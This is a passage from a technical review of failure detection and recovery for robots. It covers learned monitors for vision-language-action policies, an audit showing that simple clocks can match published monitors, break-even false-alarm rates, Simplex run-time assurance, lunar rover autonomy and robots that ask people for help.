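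Gu and colleagues tested SAFE on tasks it had not been trained on. Its simpler version had an average AUROC of 0.78 across four combinations of VLA and benchmark. The best alternative, which measures how far the features are from those of earlier rollouts, averaged 0.74. But for two of the three VLAs tested on the household tasks, at least one method that needs no failed rollouts did slightly better than SAFE.

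A cluttered table or a reworded instruction can change the internal features enough to make SAFE's threshold unreliable. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds rollouts with distracting objects, new backgrounds and paraphrased instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data. The F1 score combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. On a real robot arm, averaged over nine threshold settings, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with the VLA π0 and from 0.75 to 0.81 with the related π0-FAST.

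More than half of those test attempts failed, so raising an alarm on every attempt would have given an F1 of 0.73 with π0 and 0.77 with π0-FAST. By F1, the improved monitor was still worse than a constant alarm for π0 and only slightly better for π0-FAST. A monitor trained in simulation and calibrated on real rollouts did better than one that used only the smaller set of real rollouts, which is a more practical result. The added scenes and instructions still have to resemble the changes the robot will encounter.

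Internal features also mix the appearance of a scene with the policy's behaviour, which may explain why monitors that use them lose accuracy on new tasks. The monitor in *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's output instead. It learns from successes and failures, using the difference between successive plans, the size of the commanded movements, the elapsed time and the task description. With only the first quarter of each rollout on unseen tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.76 in four settings, compared with 0.59 to 0.71 for the simpler version of SAFE.

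### Predicting what should happen next

Sometimes each camera image looks normal on its own, but the change from one image to the next is abnormal, as when an object slides while the gripper holds still. A monitor can check for this with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after a given action. It can compare the prediction with the camera images that follow, or use the prediction to judge an action before the robot takes it.

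In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) judge an action before the robot carries it out. They first train a detector on successful and failed rollouts to estimate the risk of failure from current camera images. A second network then predicts how the detector's internal representation of the scene will change if the robot makes the proposed movements. The detector's final stage scores this predicted representation as if it came from a real image. ReAP raises an alarm if either the current or the predicted risk exceeds its threshold.

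ReAP had the highest time-weighted accuracy in all four simulated settings, averaging 0.71. FIPER had higher balanced accuracy than ReAP in two of them (0.81 compared with 0.77, and 0.82 compared with 0.79) and about the same in a third, but its alarms came later in all three. ReAP's predictions depend on the proposed action. When Liu and colleagues replaced that action with one from another attempt at the same task, the predictor's balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

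ReAP's balanced accuracy averaged 0.80 on a real robot that folded cloth, stacked plates and picked up cubes. Liu and colleagues did not let alarms stop the robot, so that they could test every monitor on the same attempts. They also timed the monitors on one graphics card, with a policy that takes 67 milliseconds per decision.

| Monitor | Evidence it uses | Recorded attempts it needs | Added time per check |
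|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO (from FAIL-Detect) | Unfamiliar observations | Successes | 10 ms |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar observations and scattered actions | Successes | 158 ms |
| Sentinel's plan comparison | Shifts between successive plans | Successes | 157 ms |
| SAFE, simpler version | The policy's internal features | Successes and failures | Almost none |
| ReAP | Current images and the predicted result of an action | Successes and failures | 10 ms for current images, 14 ms for a proposed action |

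FIPER and Sentinel's plan comparison take longest because they sample many plans at every check.

### A monitor for surgical robots

In surgery, a missed failure can injure the patient and a false alarm interrupts the operation. Huang and colleagues built FoMo-FD, a monitor for surgical robots that learns only from successful demonstrations. Its world model receives four past camera images and the next four commanded movements, and learns what range of images normally follows.

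Four steps later, the monitor runs the flow-matching network backwards on the image the camera recorded, much as logpZO does. But here the result also depends on the earlier images and the commands, so an image that looks normal by itself can get a high score if it does not follow from them.

Huang and colleagues tested FoMo-FD on four tasks, two in simulation and two on the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a widely used surgical robot. The tests covered 20 failure types. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the results were:

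| Task | Failure types | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needle pickup (simulated) | Dropped needle, insecure grasp, slipping needle, blood on the camera, unusual starting position, movements that differ from the commands | 118 of 120 | 0 of 20 |
| Placing a ring over a post (simulated) | Dropped ring, insecure grasp, slipping ring, blood on the camera, misalignment with the post, sideways drift | 112 of 120 | 2 of 20 |
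| Pulling back tissue (real) | Lost grasp, tissue that cannot move, disturbed tissue, stray needle | 39 of 40 | 0 of 20 |
| Inserting a shunt, or small tube (real) | Misalignment, disturbed shunt, sideways drift, frozen camera image | 37 of 40 | 0 of 20 |

The overall detection rate was 95.6% and the false-alarm rate was 2.5%. On the same wrist images, logpZO had the same false-alarm rate but caught only 61.9% of failures. A vision-language model caught 17.8% and raised false alarms in 16.2% of successes.

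With two false alarms in 80 successes, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be between about 0.7% and 8.7%. Huang and colleagues also trained the monitor four times from different random starting points. On average, these versions did slightly worse, catching 93.4% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 4.7%.

The first alarm came an average of 0.98 seconds after the failure began, including computing time. The delay ranged from 0.07 seconds for blood on the camera to 3.44 seconds for an unusual starting position in needle pickup. A one-second delay may be short enough for a dropped needle but too long when an instrument is pulling on tissue.

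Detection depended heavily on the camera's position. With a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, FoMo-FD raised no false alarms but caught only 46.2% of failures. Adding logpZO increased this to 64.1%, still without false alarms. A surgical team that cannot mount a camera near the instrument tip is therefore unlikely to match the main result.

The researchers deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures, for example by forcing the gripper open or adding drops of blood to the images. FoMo-FD caught 98.7% of these, but only 87.8% of the 90 failures that occurred when the policies ran without interference. The lower figure is probably the better guide to normal use, although an operating room would have a different mix of failures.

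The same world model did far worse with other scoring methods. Measuring the distance between the recorded image and a single predicted image caught only 19.7% of failures, perhaps because more than one image can be normal. Using the model's uncertainty in its prediction caught 4.1%. A robot can fail even when that uncertainty is low, so the monitor has to check the actual outcome.

All the demonstrations came from one operator, the tissue was synthetic, and the tasks were short. A longer procedure such as suturing has several phases, and eight time steps of data may not be enough for a monitor to detect whether the robot is in the right phase.

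### Why a clock can look like a good monitor

Researchers usually stop recording a successful attempt as soon as the robot finishes, and let a failed one run to the time limit. Suppose the limit is 60 seconds. Ten attempts succeed, nine of them within 35 seconds and the last after 40. Ten others fail and run for the full 60 seconds. A timer that raises an alarm after 35 seconds gives these results:

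| Outcome | Finished before the alarm | Still running at 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 9 | 1 |
| Failure | 0 | 10 |

The timer uses no information about the robot, yet it has a detection rate of 100%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a balanced accuracy of 95%. If the robot drops its object after 12 seconds, the alarm comes 23 seconds later. If the researchers had recorded every attempt for 60 seconds, the timer would have gone off in all 20 attempts, and its balanced accuracy would have been 50%.

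Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, used such a clock to audit published monitors. They also give the highest balanced accuracy that any clock can reach:

½ × (1 + D),

where D is the largest gap, at any one moment, between the share of successes and the share of failures that have already ended. In the example, D is 0.9 at 35 seconds and 1 at 40 seconds, so a timer set to 40 seconds would be perfect.

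A robot can reasonably use elapsed time, and a late task is a good reason to check on the robot. But it is a mistake to credit a monitor's camera or internal features with a result that a clock could have produced. This mistake is especially likely with scores that add up over an attempt, as in Sentinel's plan comparison and the simpler version of SAFE. Römer and colleagues had already noticed that such scores catch failed attempts mainly because these last longer.

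#### Results of the audit

Li and colleagues reran FIPER on its five original tasks and put a clock through the same calibration and scoring.

| Task | Balanced accuracy: FIPER | Balanced accuracy: clock | Time-weighted accuracy: FIPER | Time-weighted accuracy: clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting blocks | 0.661 | 0.726 | 0.542 | 0.511 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.500 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.712 | 0.971 | 0.554 | 0.525 |
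| Folding a rope into a pretzel | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.676 | 0.498 |
| Pushing a chair | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.836 | 0.833 |

The gap was largest for the T-shaped block, where every failed attempt ran to the 38-step limit. FIPER and the clock both caught nearly all the failures, but FIPER raised false alarms in 56% of successful attempts and the clock in 6%.

FIPER compared much better with the clock on time-weighted accuracy. It scored higher on all five tasks, and clearly higher on stacking and rope folding, because the clock can't signal failure until most successful attempts would have finished. This is evidence that FIPER gives some earlier warning. However, a clock set using the lengths of the test attempts could still have beaten FIPER on stacking and on the T-shaped block. Römer and colleagues had also used the test attempts to choose FIPER's settings. When Li and colleagues chose the settings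 on separate attempts, FIPER's time-weighted accuracy fell by 0.04 on average.

Comparing only the attempts still running at a fixed moment also removes the clock's advantage. A clock gives the same result for all of them, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. A quarter of the way through, FIPER's balanced accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.67 on the four tasks with enough attempts left to judge. On the T-shaped block task, it did no better than chance at any of the moments tested.

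To confirm the cause, Li and colleagues collected 816 new attempts with the vision-language-action model GR00T N1.7. They compared two conditions that differed only in when the recordings ended. The clock's balanced accuracy was 0.500 when every recording had the same length and 0.965 when recordings stopped at success.

The problem also appears with Sentinel. The clock reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89 to 1.00 under Sentinel's own alarm rule. On the real chair-pushing task, GPT-4o scored 0.95 and the clock scored 0.90, but 20 attempts are too few to show that GPT-4o was better.

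When Gu and colleagues tested SAFE, they partly guarded against the problem by cutting all attempts at a task to the length of the shortest. But tasks differ in both length and failure rate, so a clock still had an AUROC of 0.587 when Li and colleagues pooled the tasks. Li and colleagues did not rerun SAFE's trained detectors, so their audit does not show how much of SAFE's performance a clock could explain.

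Newer monitors need the same check. ReAP's training labels rise steadily from 0 at the start of a failed attempt to 1 at its end, so the detector may learn to recognize attempts that have run for a long time. ActProbe takes elapsed time as an input. If its "first quarter" means a quarter of each attempt's length, it gets 15 seconds of data from a 60-second failure but only 5 seconds from a 20-second success.

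A timer that goes off at the same point in every attempt is a less likely explanation for FoMo-FD's results, although Huang and colleagues did not test one. They marked when each failure began, and such a timer would be unlikely to match FoMo-FD's average delay of one second across 20 failure types.

#### Checks to run before trusting a score

Li and colleagues recommend five checks for anyone who reports or relies on a monitor's early warnings:

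1. State when attempts end, what the time limit is, and what share of successes and failures reach it.
2. Calculate the best score that the lengths of the attempts alone could produce.
3. Run a clock through the monitor's own calibration and scoring.
4. Compare monitors at fixed moments using only the attempts still running. Report how many successes and failures remain, and give results for each task as well as for all tasks together.
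5. Disclose whether the test attempts influenced the choice of settings, and report the score with settings chosen on other attempts.

The first two checks need only a list of outcomes and durations, so a buyer can ask for them before seeing the monitor itself.

Outperforming a monitor that uses only elapsed time is also a low standard. Li and colleagues tested whether camera images improve a monitor that already uses the task, the elapsed time, and the robot's state and actions. In 1,248 new attempts at two simulated tasks, images raised the AUROC by only 0.0035, well below the 0.02 they had set in advance as a useful gain. The policy's actions already depend on what its cameras see, so the monitor had some of the visual information without the images. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an accurate alarm may come too late for the robot to recover.

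## Choosing what the robot does when it is unsure

A warning helps only if the robot can do something better than carry on. Its options, roughly from least to most disruptive, are to gather more information, slow down, take another route, switch to a fallback, or stop. A fallback is a simpler, better-understood behaviour for when the main controller is unreliable. The robot can also call a person, but it still has to do something until that person answers.

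### What each response requires

The easiest response is usually for the robot to look again. This can take time, for example when it has to wait for a passer-by to move out of the way, and it does little to reduce epistemic uncertainty.

Slowing down leaves more time for every other response. At half its speed, and under the same braking limits, the Uber car in Tempe would have needed about 14 metres to stop instead of 42, and it could have waited until 1.4 seconds before impact to brake, instead of 2.1, and still stopped in time. But slowing down only reduces dangers that depend on speed, so a robot that has picked up the wrong medicine will still deliver it.

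A robot can take another route only if one exists and the warning comes before the robot has committed to the first. For a robot arm, the equivalent is a different grasp. A fallback requires a second controller that still works when the first fails. If both controllers depend on the same camera, mud on the lens disables both.

A robot can stop safely only if it can then stay as it is without causing harm. A warehouse cart can do this almost anywhere, but an aeroplane falls if it slows down too much. A helicopter can hover, but only with a reliable estimate of its own speed, which the Mars helicopter Ingenuity lost. If a car stops in a traffic lane, the car behind may hit it. The hard shoulder is safer, but to reach it the car must drive for several more seconds using the same perception that caused the doubt.

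A surgical robot that freezes during an incision leaves its blade in tissue that moves as the patient breathes. Easing the pressure and withdrawing the blade may be safer, but the robot has to be able to do that too, and it can fail. Designers therefore have to decide what counts as a safe state in each phase of a task and how the robot gets there.

### Planning around likely failures

A robot that can predict where it will fail may be able to avoid that place. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (Rabiee, Basich and colleagues, 2021) presents CPIP, a planner that does this for wheeled robots. Its map consists of places and the links between them. Each link has an expected travel time and a probability for each class of failure, and each class has a penalty for recovery. The planner picks the route with the lowest expected total of travel time and recovery penalties.

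Suppose a corridor takes 60 seconds and has a 10% chance of a failure that adds 10 minutes. Its expected time is 60 + 0.1 × 600 = 120 seconds. A detour that takes 90 seconds and has a 1% chance of the same failure has an expected time of 96 seconds, so the robot takes the detour.

CPIP distinguishes two classes of failure. A catastrophic failure, such as a collision, ends the task even if a person intervenes. The robot can continue with help after a non-catastrophic failure, such as halting in front of an obstacle that isn't there. Engineers have to define these classes but don't have to list the many possible causes of failure, such as blank walls and shiny floors.

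To estimate the probabilities, CPIP starts with the kind of network that Rabiee and Biswas trained to predict errors in stereo depth. This network picks out the parts of an image where the depth estimate is probably wrong. Two more networks then predict whether those errors could cause the robot's task to fail. One takes as input all the selected patches in their original positions, with the rest of the image blanked out, and the other takes one patch at a time. The blanking makes it harder for the networks to memorize the training environment. CPIP accepts a predicted failure only if both networks predict it.

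Each accepted prediction changes the link's failure probability p through its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)):

new log-odds = log-odds of the latest prediction + old log-odds − starting log-odds.

If the starting probability is 1%, a prediction of 70% raises it to 70%, and a second such prediction raises it to 99.8%. The rule treats the two predictions as independent evidence. If the same harmless reflection misled the networks on both trips, 99.8% is far too high. A filter becomes overconfident for the same reason when its readings share an error. Here the mistake may cause nothing worse than a detour.

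Rabiee and colleagues compared CPIP with a planner that learns only by counting past failures on each link. They tested both in places not included in CPIP's training data.

| Test | Tasks completed: CPIP | Tasks completed: counting failures | Failures avoided: CPIP | Failures avoided: counting failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, small maze | 11 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Real robot, whole floor of a building | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
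| Simulated city | 97 of 100 | 83 of 100 | 75 of 78 | 61 of 78 |

The simulation is the strongest evidence, since the real-robot results differ by only three and four tasks. CPIP's caution added little time. It took at most 4% longer on average than a planner that knew the true failure probabilities in advance, counting only the tasks that both planners completed.

The counting planner learns to avoid a place only after failing there, which is a serious drawback if the failure is a collision. This disadvantage should shrink as the robot spends longer in one building. In the simulated city, CPIP correctly predicted a little over 70% of failures in each class. Most of its errors involved causes that looked very different from those in its training data.

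### Handing control to a simpler controller

CPIP makes failure less likely, but it does not limit what the robot's controller can do on the chosen route. Run-time assurance adds such a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its best-known form, the Simplex architecture, which has three parts. The primary controller, which could be a VLA, performs well, but engineers may not have been able to verify it fully. The backup controller is simpler and verified. Decision logic, also verified, determines which of the two controls the robot.

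The decision logic has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still prevent harm. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it meets all safety constraints, and recoverable if the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on. A robot moving at 2 m/s toward a wall 10 cm away is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but the state isn't recoverable because the backup can't stop the robot in time.

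Suppose this robot can brake at 2 m/s². From 2 m/s, it needs 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop. If the decision logic runs every 0.1 seconds, it has to switch to the backup earlier than that, because the primary controller might accelerate at 1 m/s² until the next check. That would take the robot 0.21 metres further and raise its speed to 2.1 m/s. Braking from that speed takes 1.10 metres, so the backup has to take over while the wall is still at least 1.31 metres away. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the general rule that the primary controller may act for one more interval only if the system cannot reach an inadmissible state, either during that interval or after the switch.

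This protection does not require the primary controller to estimate its own uncertainty. The robot will brake even if a VLA assigns full confidence to a wrong action. An uncertainty estimate could still make the switch earlier and gentler.

Safety depends on the measured distance to the wall. If the sensors miss a glass door, the decision logic treats the robot as safe and leaves the primary controller in charge. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the primary controller.

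The backup can also be hard to verify, because many controllers that work well in practice are difficult to analyse in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof of the backup with checks during operation. The system keeps the last trajectory that passed the checks and can return to it at any time. The researchers prove that the architecture is safe, and in one case study it prevented collisions among simulated F-16s whose neural network controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands.

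Engineers also have to balance caution against computing time. They can calculate one set of recoverable states in advance for all conditions, which makes the runtime check fast but triggers many unnecessary switches. Calculating the set for current conditions avoids some of these switches but may overload a small onboard computer.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) presents a method that does most of the analysis in advance and adapts the result during operation. The method also allows several backup controllers, each able to recover from different states. In the test, the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at its slowest. A safety mechanism has to be designed around the slowest case, which here fitted easily within the 50-millisecond control period.

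### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

Even a safe response takes time and may interrupt an attempt that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues developed RESCUE to test whether acting on a monitor's alarms is better than ignoring them. They ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, through 1,562 simulated attempts at household tasks, of which 262 failed. Every 8 or 10 steps, they saved the complete state of the simulator and the policy so that they could return to the same moment repeatedly and try different responses, which is impossible with a real robot. They simulated 128,340 of these continuations.

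In each branch, the robot either continued or followed a fixed recovery script. In the script, it paused, lowered and opened its gripper if necessary, backed away, and returned control to the vision-language-action (VLA) model. The recoverability horizon is the last saved moment from which at least one available response has an estimated 50% or higher chance of completing the task in the time left.

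In the main test with altered scenes, OpenVLA-OFT failed 66 times. Only 14 of these failures had any saved moment from which continuing met the 50% standard, and the median horizon was step 44 of 220. With the recovery script, 33 failures had such a moment, and the median horizon was step 64. In failures where the robot later dropped an object, the horizon for continuing came a median of 34 steps before the drop, so a monitor that reacts only to visible trouble will often be too late.

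The script did not always help. For π0.5, 25 of 55 failures were recoverable with either response. For a deliberately weakened version of OpenVLA-OFT, the script reduced recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87. Whether a situation is recoverable therefore depends on what the robot can do about it, so engineers need to test each response before connecting it to an alarm.

#### The break-even false-alarm rate

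Suppose the robot's only response is to stop, reset the scene and start again. Stopping a doomed attempt saves the rest of its running time. Stopping an attempt that would have succeeded wastes a reset and requires another attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate the false-alarm rate f* at which the savings and losses are equal:

f* = p/(1 − p) × d c (T_f − t_d) / (Δ + C), with Δ = 1 + c(t_fa − T_s).

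All costs are in units of one reset. The other symbols are:

- p is the share of attempts that fail, and d is the share of failures that the monitor catches.
- c is the cost of one step of running time.
- T_f is the length of a failed attempt, and t_d is when the alarm comes in it.
- T_s is how long a successful attempt would have taken, and t_fa is when a false alarm interrupts it.
- C is the expected cost of completing the task without a monitor, including resets and retries.

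The numerator is the running cost that an alarm saves in failed attempts. Δ is the cost of an unnecessary reset minus the running time that the reset saves, and C is the cost of the replacement attempt.

Let a successful attempt cost 0.5 and a failed attempt 1, plus 1 for the reset that follows. Take an ideal detector that recognizes every failure at the first step, and assume that its false alarms also come at the first step. If 10 of 100 attempts fail, the detector saves 10 × 1 = 10 resets' worth of running time. Without it, there is one failure for every nine successes, so

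C = 0.5 + (1/9) × 2 = 0.72.

Δ is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the penalty for each false alarm is 0.5 + 0.72 = 1.22. The detector breaks even at 10/1.22 = 8.2 false alarms among the 90 successes, or about 9%. This limit is lower for a more reliable robot. If only 2 of 100 attempts fail, the detector saves 2 and the penalty for each false alarm is 1.04, so it breaks even at 1.9 false alarms among the 98 successes, or about 2%.

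RESCUE's main tests gave running time less weight, counting a typical successful attempt as equivalent to only 0.1 resets. Stopping a failure at once saved the equivalent of about 0.2 resets, while a false alarm added more than one. Even a detector that stopped every failure at once would therefore break even only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.8% to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT, which failed 14% of attempts, and 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5, which failed 11%.

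Real monitors miss failures and raise alarms late, so they break even at a lower false-alarm rate than an ideal one would. One simple monitor raised an alarm when the robot's gripper had barely moved for some time. With OpenVLA-OFT, it caught 88% of failures, on average at step 133 of 220, so its break-even false-alarm rate was 1.0%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had set its threshold for 5% false alarms, but the actual rate was 7.25%. Resetting at every alarm raised the average overhead per completed task from 0.30 to 0.38 resets.

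None of the monitors clearly lowered costs in the main tests. Using the recovery script instead of a reset made the losses 3 to 13 times smaller but produced no clear gain. Monitors did better with policies that failed more often. A version of SAFE saved time in three of six tests with the weakened policies.

All 262 failures were simulated attempts that ran out of time, and the researchers chose the costs instead of measuring them on a working robot. The results are a good reason not to automatically reset a reliable robot that can do no damage, but they don't settle what to do with a robot that can injure someone.

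#### When a failure can injure someone

The formula counts only time and resets. To include injuries, add an average harm H to the cost of each failed attempt, again in units of one reset. If one failure in 100 injures someone, and an injury is as bad as 10,000 resets, H is 100. With the costs from the worked example and an ideal detector that always stops the robot before the injury, the break-even rate becomes

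f* = p(1 + H) / (1 + p(1 + H)).

| Share of attempts that fail | No injuries (H = 0) | H = 10 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 52% | 91% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 9% |

For a robot that fails in 2% of attempts, an H of 100 raises the acceptable false-alarm rate from 2% to 67%. This assumes every alarm comes before the injury. If the detector catches half the failures in time and misses the rest, the acceptable rate falls to 33%.

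Stopping can injure people too. If one stop in 1,000 causes an injury of the same severity, the 67% falls to 14%. This is why a threshold chosen for a warehouse cart may be wrong for a surgical robot or a car on a motorway, even if their monitors are equally accurate.

These rates are upper limits, and a sensible target would be much lower. A monitor that interrupted two of every three good attempts might be better than no monitor, but its operators would soon be tempted to switch it off. A robot that needs so many interruptions to be acceptable probably shouldn't be doing the task yet.

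### When nobody can answer in time

Spacecraft often have to respond to faults without human help. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a fault can destroy a spacecraft there before engineers learn of it. Engineers therefore build in fault protection, hardware and software that detects faults and responds automatically. Its usual last resort is safe mode, in which the spacecraft suspends its mission, maintains power, temperature and communication, and waits for commands. Safe mode works well while a spacecraft is coasting between planets, but not during a landing.

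Signals take less than three seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so distance alone does not rule out remote control. Losing contact is a larger problem near the south pole. According to Robohub's *Exploring the Moon will require rovers that can think for themselves*, crater rims can block the line of sight to relay satellites, and a rover in a shadowed crater may be out of contact for its whole trip. A solar-powered rover can stop safely for a while, but it uses stored energy while it waits, and night lasts about two weeks in most places. If it waits too long, it may not have enough energy to get back into sunlight.

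#### How the CADRE rovers protect themselves

NASA's CADRE mission will send three small rovers and a base station to the Moon to explore as a team. *Planning, scheduling, and execution on the Moon* (Rabideau, Dhamani and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rovers' software decides what to do. The rovers elect a leader, which plans tasks for the team within limits on time, battery charge and processor temperature. Each rover checks its own limits before and during a task. It can delay a task that is not yet safe to start. If a task exceeds a limit, the rover ends it and issues commands that leave itself in a recoverable state. If the leader assigns an infeasible task because its information is out of date, the rover refuses it.

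The software responds more disruptively as a limit approaches. It first shortens or reschedules tasks, then stops the drive early, and finally puts the rover in a low-power mode. When the sun is high, a rover that stops driving can recharge its battery from its solar panels, but at other times it has to power down. Around lunar noon, heat is the tighter limit, and a rover can drive for only a few minutes before its processor reaches 65°C.

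A separate timer that the autonomy software can't control turns every rover off after at most 25 minutes of work and restarts it later. The planner has to stop driving and save its data before each shutdown. Like a Simplex backup, the timer works even if the more complex software fails.

Rabideau and colleagues ran the flight rovers in a cleanroom for more than nine hours as they switched between autonomous, normal and safe modes. The rovers responded correctly to sudden drops in battery charge and to temperature spikes. They stood still during these tests, while less complete models drove outdoors.

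If one rover has to stop while driving in formation, the leader tells the others to stop too, but a delayed message can leave them driving without coordination for some time. The planner's three limits also cover only quantities that sensors can measure directly. They don't include uncertainty about what the cameras see, so a rover with a full battery and a cool processor could still misjudge a crater.

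#### Current plans for lunar rovers

CADRE will travel on Intuitive Machines' IM-3 lander, which NASA's *Moon Base* launch schedule lists for early 2027. NASA's JPL, which developed the rovers, plans for them to work through the daylight of one lunar day, about 14 Earth days. Another small rover, Astrolab's FLIP, is due to launch in late 2026 to test driving technology for larger vehicles, according to Jspace News' *Griffin-1 and the Moon landers lined up to launch next* (2026).

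The larger vehicles will carry astronauts and drive without them. NASA's *Lunar Terrain Vehicle* page lists autonomous driving among their planned features. Spaceflight Now's *Next-gen astronaut Moon rovers aim for deployment ahead of Artemis 4* gives a planned lifetime distance of 400 km.

Jspace News also reports that NASA aims to launch a rover called PROMISE to the south pole in late 2028 for an 18-month mission. It is to drill for ice and work inside permanently shadowed regions. Because the rover will have a nuclear power source, waiting should be much less of a problem for it than for a solar-powered rover. It could therefore stop more readily when unsure, although it may have to wait a long time for contact with Earth.

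Engineers are also testing long drives on Earth. JPL's *NASA Testing Advanced Capabilities for Moon, Mars Rovers* (2026) describes a March 2026 test in which a prototype called ERNEST covered 26 km of California desert in 37 hours of driving over seven days, including at night. Its top speed of 1 km/h was about ten times that of the current Mars rovers. The engineers following it intervened minimally, but JPL does not say how often or why. Those details would show how often a rover in a shadowed crater might need help that it could not get.

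## Asking people for help

A person can often settle a doubt that no sensor can, such as which of two bowls a user meant. But every question takes someone's time, and the robot may have to wait for the answer. The robot therefore needs a rule for when to ask, and someone has to be free to answer.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

Much of the research builds on KnowNo, a method that Ren and colleagues developed for robots that plan with a large language model. KnowNo gives the model the user's instruction and a written description of the scene, then prompts it for four different next steps. It adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", shuffles the five and labels them A to E. It then asks the model which letter is right and records the probability the model assigns to each letter. Scoring whole sentences would work less well because longer descriptions of the same step tend to get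 lower probabilities.

These probabilities are not calibrated, so KnowNo uses conformal prediction to set a threshold. Ren and colleagues collected 400 example scenarios, marked the correct option in each and recorded the model's confidence in it. For a success target of 85%, the basic rule sets the threshold at the 60th lowest of these confidences, which the correct option reaches in 341 of the 400 scenarios. They set it slightly lower in case their examples were unrepresentative by chance. The robot keeps every option that reaches the threshold. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise it asks the user to choose.

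Suppose there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter, and the threshold is 0.15. The scores below are invented.

| Option | "Place the bowl in the microwave" | "Place the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Put the metal bowl in the microwave | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Put the plastic bowl next to the microwave | 0.09 | 0.03 |
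| Put the metal bowl next to the microwave | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| An option not listed here | 0.05 | 0.02 |

After the first instruction, two options pass the threshold, so the robot asks which bowl to use. After the second, only one passes, so the robot goes ahead. A higher success target lowers the threshold. With a threshold of 0.03, the robot would ask even after the second instruction, although that instruction was clear.

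The robot gives no warning when the only option above the threshold is wrong. If the model gave the metal bowl a score of 0.86 and the plastic bowl 0.10, the robot would put the metal bowl in the microwave without asking. An 85% success target allows up to 15% of tasks to fail, either in this way or because the robot asks the user but doesn't offer the right option, so the user halts it. A 15% failure rate may be acceptable for sorting toys, but it is far too high where a mistake could start a fire.

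### What the guarantee assumes

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds up the model's uncalibrated probabilities, starting with the most likely option, until the sum reaches a chosen threshold. They adjusted the threshold so that both methods would choose correct plans equally often.

| Test on a real robot | Method | Correct plan | Task completed | Attempts with a request for help |
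|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting toy food | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting toy food | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Office kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Office kitchen | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Office kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |

Ren and colleagues reported an overall reduction in help of 10% to 24%. The largest reduction came in simulated tasks with vague directions, such as putting a block "next to" a bowl when the user had a particular side in mind. On the real robots, KnowNo still asked for help in most attempts, partly because the researchers had deliberately made many instructions ambiguous.

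The guarantee assumes that the written description of the scene is correct. If the vision software reports the metal bowl as plastic, the model scores the wrong options. The guarantee also covers only the choice of plan, not whether the robot can carry it out. In the kitchen, the robot had a correct plan in 87% of attempts but completed the task in only 76%, which is below the 85% target. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses complete rollouts to calibrate the threshold for asking an expert, so a dropped bowl counts as a failure.

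The third assumption is that the user answers faithfully. The guarantee no longer holds if a hurried user picks the wrong bowl. When several options are acceptable, the proof also requires the user to pick the one the model rated highest among them, so the robot lists the options from highest to lowest rating.

KnowNo's guarantee holds even with a poor language model. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, the model favoured answers labelled D and E whatever they stood for. KnowNo still met its planning target, but it asked for help in 86% of cases. A robot that plans poorly can therefore have a high success rate if that rate includes human help, so evaluators should also look at the help rate.

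### Asking fewer and better questions

The help rate does not show whether the robot's questions make sense. If a user asks for a soda and the robot offers a Coke, a Sprite or an apple, KnowNo's measures count this as a success. Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) use this example in *Introspective Planning* to argue for further measures, including how often the robot asks when the task is clear and how often it is wrong when it acts without asking.

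Liang and colleagues give a language model worked examples to draw on. For each of 400 tasks, people mark the valid options and the model explains why they are valid. For a new task, the software adds the three most similar examples to the prompt, and the model reasons about ambiguity and safety before it scores the options. They tested this with GPT-4 on 200 household tasks, some involving hazards such as metal in a microwave. The two methods with a calibrated threshold had a target success rate of 85%.

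| Method | Correct option kept | Asked for help | Asked although the task was clear | Wrong when acting without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning, calibrated threshold | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning, model picks the options directly | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0% | 3.8% |

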